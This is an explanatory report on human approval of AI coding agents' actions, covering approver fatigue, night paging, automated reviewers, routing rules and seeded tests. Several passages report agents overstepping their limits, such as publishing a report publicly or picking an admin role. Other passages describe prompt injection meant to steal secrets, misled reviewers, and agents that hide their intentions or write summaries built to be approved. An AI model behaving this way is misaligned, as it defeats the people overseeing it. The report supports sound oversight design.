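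Studies of medical errors are more relevant to approvals. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* cites a randomised trial in intensive care in which eliminating shifts of 24 hours or more reduced serious errors. Because schedules were assigned at random, the trial is good evidence that very long shifts cause mistakes.

The same paper analyzes 17,003 monthly survey reports from 2,737 first-year doctors in the United States. Their odds of reporting a serious error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four of these long shifts as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more. The analysis compared each doctor's months with each other, so differences between careful and careless doctors can't explain the result. But the doctors decided for themselves whether fatigue had caused an error. Someone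 who has just worked five 24-hour shifts is more likely to blame tiredness for a mistake, so the ratios probably exaggerate the effect.

Long shifts may become dangerous well before 24 hours. *Impact of shift durations on sleep, fatigue, and wellness among neonatologists* cites a systematic review in which doctors in training made serious errors more often on schedules with shifts longer than 16 hours than on schedules that capped shifts at 16 hours.

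A night shift does not always impair skilled judgement, however. *Diagnostic Reasoning for ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction (STEMI) Interpretation Is Preserved Despite Fatigue* (Kellogg, Coute and Garra, 2015) reports a test of 23 emergency doctors in their third year of training. Each doctor read ten difficult heart tracings and decided, for each one, whether to call in the team that reopens blocked arteries. Five tracings came from patients having a heart attack, and five only looked as if they did. The doctors took the test once during the day and again at least a month later, at the end of a night shift.

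| | Day | After a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks missed (of 115) | 37 | 37 |
| False alarms (of 115) | 37 | 35 |
| d′ | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Median sleepiness (1 to 7) | 2 | 5 |

After the night shift, the doctors were much sleepier, but they were no worse at telling the two kinds of tracing apart and no more inclined to say yes. This study is the best comparison here for an approval step because it measured both kinds of error in a yes-or-no decision.

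The study has two main weaknesses. Everyone took the day test first and saw the same tracings both times, so practice could have hidden a decline. The study was designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Its result, like that of Soares and colleagues' study of interrupted physicians, probably applies better to a routine repair than to an unfamiliar script.

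### Do many decisions wear people out?

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. The paper suggests that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged.

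Critics doubt that the cases came in a random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, offered another explanation. Favourable rulings take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be refusals. Simulations showed that this could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings without any change in judgement.

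Research on medical helplines has produced conflicting results. Allan and colleagues (2019) studied 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline and found that the odds of a nurse sending a caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break. But Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no such effect among nurses on a Swedish helpline. Calls reached those nurses in a nearly random order, which avoids the main problem with the parole study. The Swedish result is a good reason not to assume that a long run of decisions always damages judgement.

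If decision fatigue is real, it pushes people toward the easiest answer, which depends on the job. A judge's easiest answer is to refuse parole, and a nurse's is to refer the caller. An approver's is usually to allow the action, since a refusal may need a reason and leaves the work unfinished.

Decision fatigue or habituation could explain why the catch rate fell during Anthropic's test sessions. A break should help an approver who is tired, but may do little for one who has learned that prompts are almost always harmless. Limiting the number of requests helps in either case, so a team can do that without knowing the cause.

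### Limits on night pages

Software companies have long had to decide how often they can disturb on-call engineers. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because handling an incident, finding its cause and writing it up takes about six hours on average.

Google based that limit on the time engineers need for follow-up work, not on how well they decide at 3 a.m. No published study appears to compare the mistakes engineers make when paged at night with those they make when paged during the day. Two incidents a night may be far too many for someone who also has to work the next day.

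A team should count how often it wakes people as well as how many approval requests it sends. Suppose an approver waits 30 minutes to become fully alert, takes four minutes to decide, and then needs another 30 minutes to fall asleep again. The approver loses more than an hour of sleep to one request. Handling four requests together at 3 a.m. would take about an hour and a quarter of sleep, compared with more than four hours if they were spread over the night. Once the approver is awake, the software should therefore show any other request that can't wait until morning.

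Kovac and colleagues report that being on call is associated with shorter sleep even on nights without calls. Adding a second or third approver to the rota as a precaution can therefore shorten that person's sleep, even if nobody pages them.

### Rules for waking an approver

The approval step can treat a request differently depending on whether it can wait and whether anyone can undo the action.

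| Request during the night | What the software does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Can wait until morning | Holds the action and sends no page | The agent may sit idle, and requests pile up for the morning |
| Urgent and easy to reverse | Pages the approver, who can answer immediately | Lost sleep, and some mistakes to undo |
| Urgent and irreversible, with a qualified colleague awake elsewhere | Sends the request to that colleague | A second team that knows the system |
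| Urgent and irreversible, with everyone asleep | Pages the approver and enables "allow" after 30 minutes, or sooner if a second person agrees | A longer outage, or another person's sleep |

Whoever writes an approval rule that pages someone at night should have to explain what would get worse before morning if the request waited. If they can't, it should wait. An agent that stops at 2 a.m. and gets an answer at 8 a.m. loses six hours, but the approver can avoid much of this delay by preparing before bed. They can ask the agent which decisions it expects to need overnight, answer those while alert, and give it other work for the rest of the night. Kovac and colleagues recommend similar preparation for emergency workers, so that they have less to think about when they wake.

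The 30-minute waiting period should start when the approver responds to the page, and they shouldn't be able to skip it just because they feel fine. They can use the time to open the logs, check the backups and read the request. "Refuse" and "pause" should work immediately. The delay can be expensive. In the earlier outage example, at $2,000 a minute, half an hour costs $60,000. Even 30 minutes may be too short for an approver who has slept badly for several nights, so asking a second person is better.

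Some ways of waking up faster look promising, but none justifies dropping the wait. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026) divided 42 people into three groups. After waking, one group spent five minutes on breathing exercises, stretches and squats, while a control group pressed a key from time to time. In the first 20 minutes after waking, the exercise group reacted 49 milliseconds faster on average and had 2.3 fewer lapses of attention per test. The groups were small, the participants knew which treatment they were getting, and the study did not test their decisions. But the routine costs nothing and fits easily into the waiting period.

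In a study that Fischer and colleagues describe, a 30-second sprint on an exercise bike made people feel less sleepy but did not clearly improve their thinking. Such a sprint may be worse than doing nothing, because an approver who feels more alert than they are may check less. Caffeine may keep the approver awake afterwards, and the best evidence is for taking it before a planned nap, which doesn't help with an unexpected page.

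Kovac and colleagues recommend double-checking critical tasks after waking, but they found few field tests of whether such measures prevent errors. The best person to do the second check is someone who was already awake. If both people have just woken up, each should read the request and answer before seeing the other's decision. Two people who each catch half of the harmful actions would together catch 75% if their mistakes were unrelated. They will catch fewer in practice, because both see the same request and may miss the same thing. If either can block a request, they will also refuse more acceptable actions than one person would.

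A company with offices in Dublin and Sydney can send most night requests to people at their desks. This avoids both sleep inertia and the body clock's low point, so it is the best solution where it is possible. It also needs more people. Google recommends at least eight engineers for an on-call rota at one site, or six at each of two sites, 12 in total. The remote team needs the same access and enough practice with the system to recognise an unusual request. Without that practice, they may make worse decisions than a drowsy engineer who knows the system.

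A smaller company can pay someone to work through the night instead. That person avoids sleep inertia but still has to make decisions when the body clock makes people least alert. They should sleep in the daytime before the shift, and once they have been awake for 16 hours, they shouldn't be the only approver for irreversible actions.

One incident can involve several of these rules. Suppose that at 3:10 a.m. an agent detects an intruder using a stolen access key. It proposes to disable the key and delete the three servers the intruder reached. Disabling the key is urgent and easy to reverse, so the woken approver can allow it immediately. Deleting the servers would destroy customer data and evidence of the break-in, so the software can hold the deletion until the security team starts work. In the meantime, it can cut the servers off from the network to stop the intruder from using them.

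The approver may not get back to sleep until 4:30 a.m. They should start work later than usual that day, and someone else should handle requests to approve irreversible actions. The team loses a morning of the approver's time, which is another reason to ask whether the page was necessary.

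## Deciding which requests go to whom and when

Nobody needs to wake an approver if a sandbox, a rule or an automated reviewer can deal with the action. A team should therefore try these first, and choose an approver, a device and a moment only for the requests that remain. It can ask five questions in this order:

1. Can we prevent the harm, or make the action easy to undo?
2. Would a fixed rule give the right answer every time?
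3. Can an automated reviewer judge the action from the user's instructions and the agent's recent work?
4. If not, who knows the missing fact?
5. What device does that person need, and should they answer now or later?

### Settling requests without a person

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, and it works equally well at any hour. It can also remove most approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. An automated reviewer instead allowed 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other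 three. The figures are illustrative and come from OpenAI's own staff, so other teams may see quite different proportions.

By default, Codex has no network access and can usually change only the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, it allows the network addresses it expects Codex to need, blocks the ones it doesn't want, and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones, according to *Running Codex safely*. If too many harmless actions still need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox, for example by giving the agent a scratch folder. But an agent can still destroy unsaved work inside the project folder, so the team also needs backups.

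Fixed rules suit actions that always deserve the same answer. Anthropic's reviewer in Claude Code will block a push if the user has said "don't push", but it can lose that instruction when the software shortens a long conversation, whereas a fixed deny rule stays in force. A rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, so Claude Code ignores such broad allow rules while automated review is on.

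An automated reviewer is useful when the right answer depends on what the user asked for. For example, deleting a branch is fine if the user named it, but not if the agent guessed which one to delete. In Claude Code, the user can clear some blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. "You can force-push" is too vague, and each approval normally covers one action. An approver can therefore approve a specific action at their desk in the afternoon, even if the agent won't reach it until midnight.

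Anthropic removes the contents of files and web pages from the input to Claude Code's automated reviewer, so that hostile text in them can't manipulate it directly. OpenAI's reviewer does receive relevant tool outputs and can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. Neither has a record of a phone call in which a customer agreed to ten minutes of downtime. It makes sense to ask a person when they know a missing fact like this, so whom to ask depends on which fact is missing. For a database deletion, the right person is probably the owner of the data, who may not be the person who started the agent.

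### How three products hand requests to people

Anthropic made automated review the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. It later became the default for new terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283, except where an organisation uses the special configuration for American health data or where a setting or unsupported model prevents it.

OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, recommends starting with manual approval for most tasks. Codex users have to opt in to automated review, and those using the desktop app turn it on in the settings. In October 2026, GitHub released a similar option called "assisted permissions" for its coding agent, Copilot (GitHub, 2026).

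| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting mode | Automated review | Manual approval | Chosen by the user or their company |
| If the reviewer objects or has doubts | Blocks the action, and the agent looks for another way | Denies the action, and the agent finds a safer way or asks | Asks the user |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Does not apply |

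Copilot sends the approver every request that isn't clearly safe, as soon as it comes up. Claude Code and Codex let the agent look for another way first, so they should interrupt the approver less often, but with requests that are likely to be harder.

Three blocks in a row in Claude Code are unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic measured a false refusal rate of 0.4% on ordinary traffic. If those mistakes were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries, and reaching 20 in total would take about 5,000 reviewed actions. When the prompt appears, either the reviewer keeps misunderstanding the team's systems or the agent keeps trying something dangerous.

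According to Anthropic, the automated reviewer usually lacks information about the team's systems. Approvers who learn this may start allowing these prompts out of habit, including the rare one where the agent is doing something dangerous. Allowing the action also turns automated review back on, so approving quickly is the easiest way to get the agent working again.

Users can't change either limit, and the prompt appears as soon as the agent reaches one, even if the approver is in a meeting. If an unattended run has no way to ask anyone, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with other work. Codex instead ends the agent's turn, so the user doesn't have to answer immediately, but the agent is left idle. The user can later allow one retry of the exact action the reviewer denied, but the reviewer checks it again and may still deny it.

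None of these rules depends on the approver's device, workload or hour, but a team can add one that does. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a script that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro wrote before Claude Code had automated review. The script sent each pending action to a small model, allowed the routine 90%, and posted sensitive actions to Slack for a person to review. A similar script could hold a request until the approver is free, then show it to them with the earlier blocked actions.

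### When users write the rules

Teams can also ask users to write rules before the agent starts. Yan tested this with 35 people, who supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions as the two groups described earlier. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model handled some actions | Wrote their own rules |
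|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The rules cut the number of prompts but did not clearly save time.

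Most of the rules did not decide requests in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The agent attempted 245 overreach actions in this group. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 produced prompts, of which participants approved 133.

That is an approval rate of 67%, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt for those actions. But this can't explain the gap, because 60% of all 245 actions still went ahead. The experiment can't show why people with rules were more permissive. One guess is that they may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk. Their earlier preferences didn't hold them back much either. In 24 of 56 cases, they approved an overreach action that they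 had earlier said the assistant should never take.

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then added more people to the group with rules. Among those assigned at random, the group with rules trailed the people who approved everything by even more, 25 percentage points, but it had only 16 members.

Every attempt to read private data in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule for private information would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule. If everyone had, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach instead of 40%. Participants couldn't know this when they wrote their rules, though, and broad bans can also block required actions, as "never" rules for other kinds of action did in 11 cases.

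Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to recipients the user has often approved and asking about new ones. For reversible actions, the paper also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A user who is away from the screen can't use the countdown and is protected only by the ability to undo the action, so a team should test that undo works before using a countdown.

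A real system also has to sort tools into the right categories. When Yan tested a model on this, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. The experiment with people used categories that the researcher had checked, so its results don't reflect these errors.

A plain "ask" rule sends the request to the approver wherever they are. A more useful rule specifies whom to ask and under what conditions, for example "ask the database owner, at a desk, during working hours".

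### Asking now or in 15 minutes

Suppose an agent wants to change a production database while the approver is in a meeting with only a phone. The approver will be back at their desk in 15 minutes. There is a 1% chance that the action would cause a loss of $500,000. The approver would catch a harmful action 30% of the time now and 60% of the time at the desk. All these numbers are invented, but the method works with real ones:

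expected loss = chance of harm × size of loss × (1 − catch rate)

Asking now leaves an expected loss of $3,500 and asking later leaves $2,000, so waiting saves $1,500 before the cost of the delay. The software should wait if the delay costs less than $100 a minute and ask now if it costs more. At $10 a minute, the delay costs $150 in total, while at $200 a minute it costs $3,000.

The catch rates are the weakest part of the calculation, because few teams have measured them. The next table shows how the answer changes if they are wrong.

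| Catch rate now | Catch rate in 15 minutes | Waiting saves | Waiting pays if a minute of delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | $1,500 | $100 |
| 10% | 60% | $2,500 | $167 |
| 5% | 17% | $600 | $40 |
| 30% | 40% | $500 | $33 |
| 30% | 30% | $0 | Waiting never pays |

The third row uses the rates of Anthropic's testers late and early in their sessions. A 15-minute wait might not produce that much improvement, but the row shows how much a gap of that size would matter.

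Only the difference between the two catch rates matters. At $10 a minute, waiting is worthwhile if it raises the catch rate by more than 3 percentage points. At $200 a minute, it has to raise the catch rate by more than 60 points, so an approver who catches 30% now would have to catch more than 90% later. The team can therefore be quite wrong about the catch rates and still make the right choice at either cost. It needs better estimates when a minute costs about $50 or $100.

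If a team thinks waiting is equally likely to add 30 points or nothing, it can use the average of 15 points. Waiting then saves $750 and is worthwhile as long as the delay costs no more than $50 a minute.

The chance of harm matters just as much. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, waiting saves only $150, and a delay costing $10 a minute would cancel that out. If an automated reviewer has handled the safe requests and 5% of the rest are harmful, waiting saves $7,500 and is worthwhile as long as delay costs less than $500 a minute. An approver who gets only the requests the reviewer couldn't settle should therefore usually be able to wait for a good moment. Claude Code's fallback instead asks for approval immediately.

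Instead of waiting, the request can go to a colleague at a desk. If that colleague also has a catch rate of 60%, this saves the same $1,500 with almost no delay. The approver can also refuse the request and let the agent look for a safer way, which is best if the action isn't worth much.

The formula leaves out false refusals, but they may matter little here. If refusing an acceptable action costs $2,000 and waiting lowers the false refusal rate from 5% to 2%, including them adds only about $60 to the savings. The formula also assumes that the action is no more dangerous after 15 minutes, so the software still has to recheck the target.

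### A routing table for three actions

The table below covers requests that no rule or automated reviewer has settled. It excludes, for example, restarting one of five identical servers, which a rule may already let the agent do without asking. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Action | Approver at a desk | Approver on a phone | Approver just woken |
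|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Ask now | Ask now if the request shows who will lose service and the approver can stop the restart | Page only if customers are affected. Accept an immediate answer if the restart is safe to repeat |
| Delete production data | Ask the data's owner, and show what the backup can't restore | Hold until the owner is at a desk. Allow only "refuse" on the phone | Hold until morning. If it can't wait, ask a qualified colleague who is awake |
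| Send an external message | Ask now, and show the full text, recipients and attachments | Ask now if everything fits on the screen. Otherwise hold | Hold until morning. In an emergency, use a text that the team approved in advance |

An approver can reasonably approve a short email on a phone because the screen can show almost everything they need. For a deletion, they often have to check other systems, so a clear phone screen may not be enough. They can usually approve a restart from any device, though it may interrupt customers' work. The software should save any useful logs before asking for approval.

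The engineers Vorwerck interviewed make similar exceptions. One at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let automated review approve emails or Slack messages to other people. The Nuro engineer lets agents work through the night, but personally checks code reviews before they go to colleagues. These examples come from Anthropic's customers in promotional material, so they show what some experienced users choose but aren't evidence of which choice prevents the most harm. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

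### Should people still approve single actions?

One argument for replacing most single-action approvals with automated review is that people clicking through prompts had a catch rate of 13.6% in Anthropic's test, compared with 89% for its automated reviewer. Frequent prompts can also lead users to remove protections. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch to a mode without a sandbox, and others write overly broad allow rules. Even if people reviewed each prompt perfectly, a prompt system they end up switching off might prevent less harm than an imperfect automated reviewer they leave on.

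OpenAI's tests suggest that an automated reviewer can spare users most interruptions. It approved 99.1% of requests from real internal work that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and 99.3% of cases in which hostile text tried to make the agent run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. That last figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those misses less serious. They did not measure how many of these cases people would have caught.

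Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its products with OpenAI's. With automated review on, none of 720 attacks with hostile text succeeded against Claude models, while 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But only 0.09% on average succeeded against Claude models without any reviewer, so the test provides little evidence about how much protection Anthropic's reviewer adds. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 19% in its unrestricted mode, which has neither the reviewer nor the sandbox. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

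An automated reviewer can also miss harmful actions. OpenAI's reviewer checks only actions that need permission to leave the sandbox, so harm done inside the sandbox may go unchecked. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that an agent hiding its intentions might write a harmless-looking request. A weakness in the reviewer can affect every session that uses it, whereas different people may overlook different things.

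Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems wears down the attention and expertise that oversight requires. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it needs help. An approver who sees only three out of 10,000 actions may not know what the agent has been doing.

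Mitchell and colleagues want designers to give the overseer's needs the same priority as the agent's abilities. Among their proposals are:

- asking approvers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- grouping related actions for review
- enforcing breaks and sharing long tasks between shifts
- having people regularly do the work without AI
- choosing approvers who don't benefit from a yes

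They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on tired people's approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to judge, while an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong or create false trust, and don't help someone who has been approving requests for hours. The third is that better training will make agents so reliable that oversight becomes unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could make oversight worse.

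The paper makes an argument and reviews earlier research, but it reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence is indirect, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The paper doesn't show how quickly an approver's skill fades, or whether regular practice would restore it. It also acknowledges that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

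However, Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks and limits on what an agent can do alone, rather than constant prompts, so that approvers can concentrate on decisions that need human judgement. Anthropic still recommends human review of the most serious changes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether people can judge the hard cases well after software has taken over the routine ones.

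On present evidence, it is better to replace most single-action approvals, because they depend on a level of care that people rarely show after dozens of prompts. Separate approvals still make sense for actions that are hard to undo or affect people outside the team. These should be few enough that the approver has time to look into each one, and the approver should do some of the underlying work to stay in practice.

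### Who answers for a mistake

An automated reviewer can't be accountable for the damage it allows. The Gusto engineer who checks production work by hand expressed the usual view: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) describe a similar principle in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means adding it to the shared code. The team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reversed changes. Those measures would miss harm that nobody has noticed yet, such as a leaked password.

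Making one person responsible for the result works fairly well for code, because they can inspect it before it goes live. Once an agent has deleted a table or sent an email, it is too late for that check. If an automated reviewer allows the deletion while the developer is asleep, the developer is responsible for a decision they had no chance to make. Someone who approves their 300th prompt of the day is recorded as having made the decision, but may have given it little thought.

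It is fairer to divide responsibility by who could have prevented the mistake. The people who configure the sandbox and rules should answer for what the agent can do without asking. Whoever turns on automated review for a company should know roughly how much it misses and decide which actions it may approve. GitHub gives company administrators this kind of control by letting them disable modes and choose the default for new sessions. An approver should answer for a request only if they had the evidence and enough time to judge it.

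For every action, the log should record which rule, automated reviewer or person allowed it. For a person's approval, it should also record what the screen showed, which device they used and how long they had. After a mistake, the team can then see whether to change the rule, the automated reviewer or the conditions under which the approver decided.

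## Testing whether the setting matters in your own system

To find out whether an approver's setting affects their decisions, a team has to compare many decisions, and the comparison is fair only if the requests in each setting are equally hard. If an approver allowed a harmful action on a phone at 11 p.m. with six other requests waiting, the team can't tell from the log of that one decision whether the phone, the hour or the queue contributed to the mistake.

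### Why logs alone mislead

Suppose approvers catch 60% of obvious harmful requests and 10% of subtle ones, whatever device they use. They tend to answer simple requests by phone and leave complicated ones for their desks:

| Harmful requests caught | On a phone | At a desk |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 18 of 30 | 6 of 10 |
| Subtle | 1 of 10 | 3 of 30 |
| All | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |

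Approvers seem to do twice as well on phones, although the device made no difference. At night, they may instead seem to do worse than the hour alone would explain, because incidents bring harder and more urgent requests.

The team can limit the comparison to requests of similar difficulty, but this corrects only for differences the team has recorded. For example, if an approver postpones a request because something about it seems odd, the log won't contain that reason.

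Most logs also don't show which decisions were correct. After an approver refuses an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Without that information, Yu and colleagues couldn't tell careless approval of agents' code from justified trust. They found that people who reviewed several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. Approval of a fourth agent fell, but there was very little data on it. An improvement in just one agent is therefore unlikely to explain the increases, but all three may have improved.

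Logs are more useful for deciding what to test. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals by one person for a second look. If those checks find mistakes mostly in approvals made on phones, the team has a good reason to run a trial of phones.

### What to record with each decision

| Record | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Device that received the request and device used to answer | Shows when people switch, which they may do for harder requests |
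| Hour in the approver's time zone, and whether the software paged them | Separates night-shift workers from people who have just woken up |
| Time since the approver's last activity | A few seconds suggests an interruption, and several hours at night suggests sleep |
| Queue length when the approver opened the request | Shows the pressure they could see |
| Earlier requests that day and since the last break, from all agents | Helps separate a long day from a long run of prompts |
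| Details opened, and for how long | Shows which evidence they could have used, though not whether they understood it |
| Later outcome | Gives the right answer, if somebody checks |

For the last row, someone should check a random sample of both allowed and refused actions after a fixed time, such as 30 days, not just the actions that caused complaints.

These records also show when people sleep and how fast they work. The team should tell approvers what it collects and keep the data out of performance reviews.

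### Planting requests that can't do harm

A seeded test supplies the right answer in advance. Anthropic changed only the text of a prompt, but a team can go further and attach no command to the test at all:

1. The software chooses an approver at a time when no incident is in progress.
2. It shows them a request that describes a dangerous action but contains nothing a program could run.
3. It records the answer and immediately tells the approver that the request was a test.
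4. It discards any permission the approver granted.

The last step is easy to forget, but without it, an approver who allows a fake deletion and chooses "always allow" could give the agent real permission to delete files. The agent should also never see the test, because it might react to the refusal of something it hadn't proposed. It's also important to tell the approver immediately that the request was a test, because someone who thinks an agent tried to copy the customer database may start shutting systems down.

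Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a similar "forced error" mode in its non-binding guide to human oversight. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose to see whether the doctor notices. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real one. A request with no command behind it removes most of that danger, but a software bug could still reintroduce some of it. The team should first try to make a planted action run in a test environment, and use planted actions in live work only if that attempt fails.

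Testing only in a separate environment is safer but less realistic. Most developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, so the catch rate measured there may be lower than in real use.

Good test cases resemble mistakes that agents actually make. Anthropic describes two that its automated reviewer stopped inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent, asked to set up read-only billing access, chose a role with full administrative control. Both actions grew out of ordinary tasks, so an approver could mistake them for routine. A trial should include such cases as well as blatant ones, because a bad setting may impair approvers' judgment only on the subtle ones.

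### Assigning the setting by chance

To test the device, the software can randomly assign each seeded test to phone or desktop and send the request only there. Both versions should show the same facts in the same order. If the phone app cuts off long commands, the trial can show whether people make worse decisions on that app, but not whether the small screen or the missing text is the cause. To test timing, the software can randomly either ask immediately or wait for the next natural break.

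Some approvers will see a request on their phone and wait until they can open it at a desk. The analysis should still count it as a phone request, because otherwise the phone group would lose the requests that made people hesitate. An approver who postpones a test request has neither caught nor missed it, so the team should report postponements separately.

Waking people at random is harder to justify, because someone can lose more than an hour of sleep to a single page. The team could pay volunteers for one test night and give them the next morning off. It could also test people who are already awake after a real incident, but it wouldn't learn how they decide in the first minutes after waking.

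The trial also has to measure false refusals. The software can randomly assign real requests to devices too, provided they can safely wait and fit on a phone screen. Someone who doesn't know which device the approver used should judge whether each refusal was right. A few planted requests should look alarming but be harmless, such as deleting an empty folder named "production".

### How many tests the trial needs

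Suppose approvers catch 20% of dangerous requests at a desk, and the team wants to know whether the rate falls to 10% on a phone. For two catch rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tests needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. In this case:

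n = 7.84 × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9] / 0.1² = 196

This assumes that every answer is independent. But some people are more careful than others, so ten answers from one approver provide less information than one answer from each of ten people. If the correlation between one approver's answers is 0.1, the team has to multiply the number of tests by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. That gives about 373 tests per group, or 38 approvers with ten tests each. The team can check the assumed 0.1 with a small pilot.

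| Fall in catch rate | Tests per group if independent | Tests per group with ten per approver | Approvers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 95 | 179 | 18 |
| 17% to 5% | 103 | 196 | 20 |
| 20% to 10% | 196 | 373 | 38 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 730 | 73 |
| 20% to 15% | 902 | 1,714 | 172 |

The second row is the gap between early and late prompts in Anthropic's study. Most companies cannot detect small differences. Giving each person more tests helps only up to a point. With 20 tests each, a trial to detect the fall from 20% to 10% still needs 29 approvers per group, and it needs at least 20 however many tests each person gets.

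Comparing each approver with themselves requires far fewer approvers. If everyone gets five tests on a phone and five at a desk, a careful person raises the catch rate in both settings, so their carefulness largely cancels out of the difference. Under the same assumptions, the multiplier falls from 1.9 to 0.9, and the trial needs 177 tests in each setting, or 36 approvers in total instead of 76. It needs more if phones affect some people much more than others. Each approver should see different commands in the two settings, in random order, and each command should appear equally often on both devices.

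A team with six approvers would still need about 60 tests per person, which would take more than a year at one test per person per week. Just 20 seeded tests could reveal a more basic problem much sooner. If approvers catch none of them, the true catch rate is probably below about 17%, and fixing the approval step matters more than comparing devices.

Measuring false refusals takes more requests because they are rarer. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,137 acceptable requests per group, before allowing for differences between people. Most of these can be real requests.

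The setting may still matter even if a trial finds no clear difference. With 373 tests per group, catch rates of 20% at a desk and 18% on a phone would be compatible with anything from a 10-point fall to a 6-point rise on phones. The team should report that range, not just "no significant difference".

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used seeded tests during live screening for years. Their X-ray machines project pictures of bombs, guns and knives onto images of real luggage, a method called threat image projection. The screener must respond to each image and then learns whether it contained a planted threat. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

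In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The airport's average hit rate was 88%, but the screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Images with the threat inside a bag had such problems 8% of the time, compared with 65% for those with the threat among loose items in a tray.

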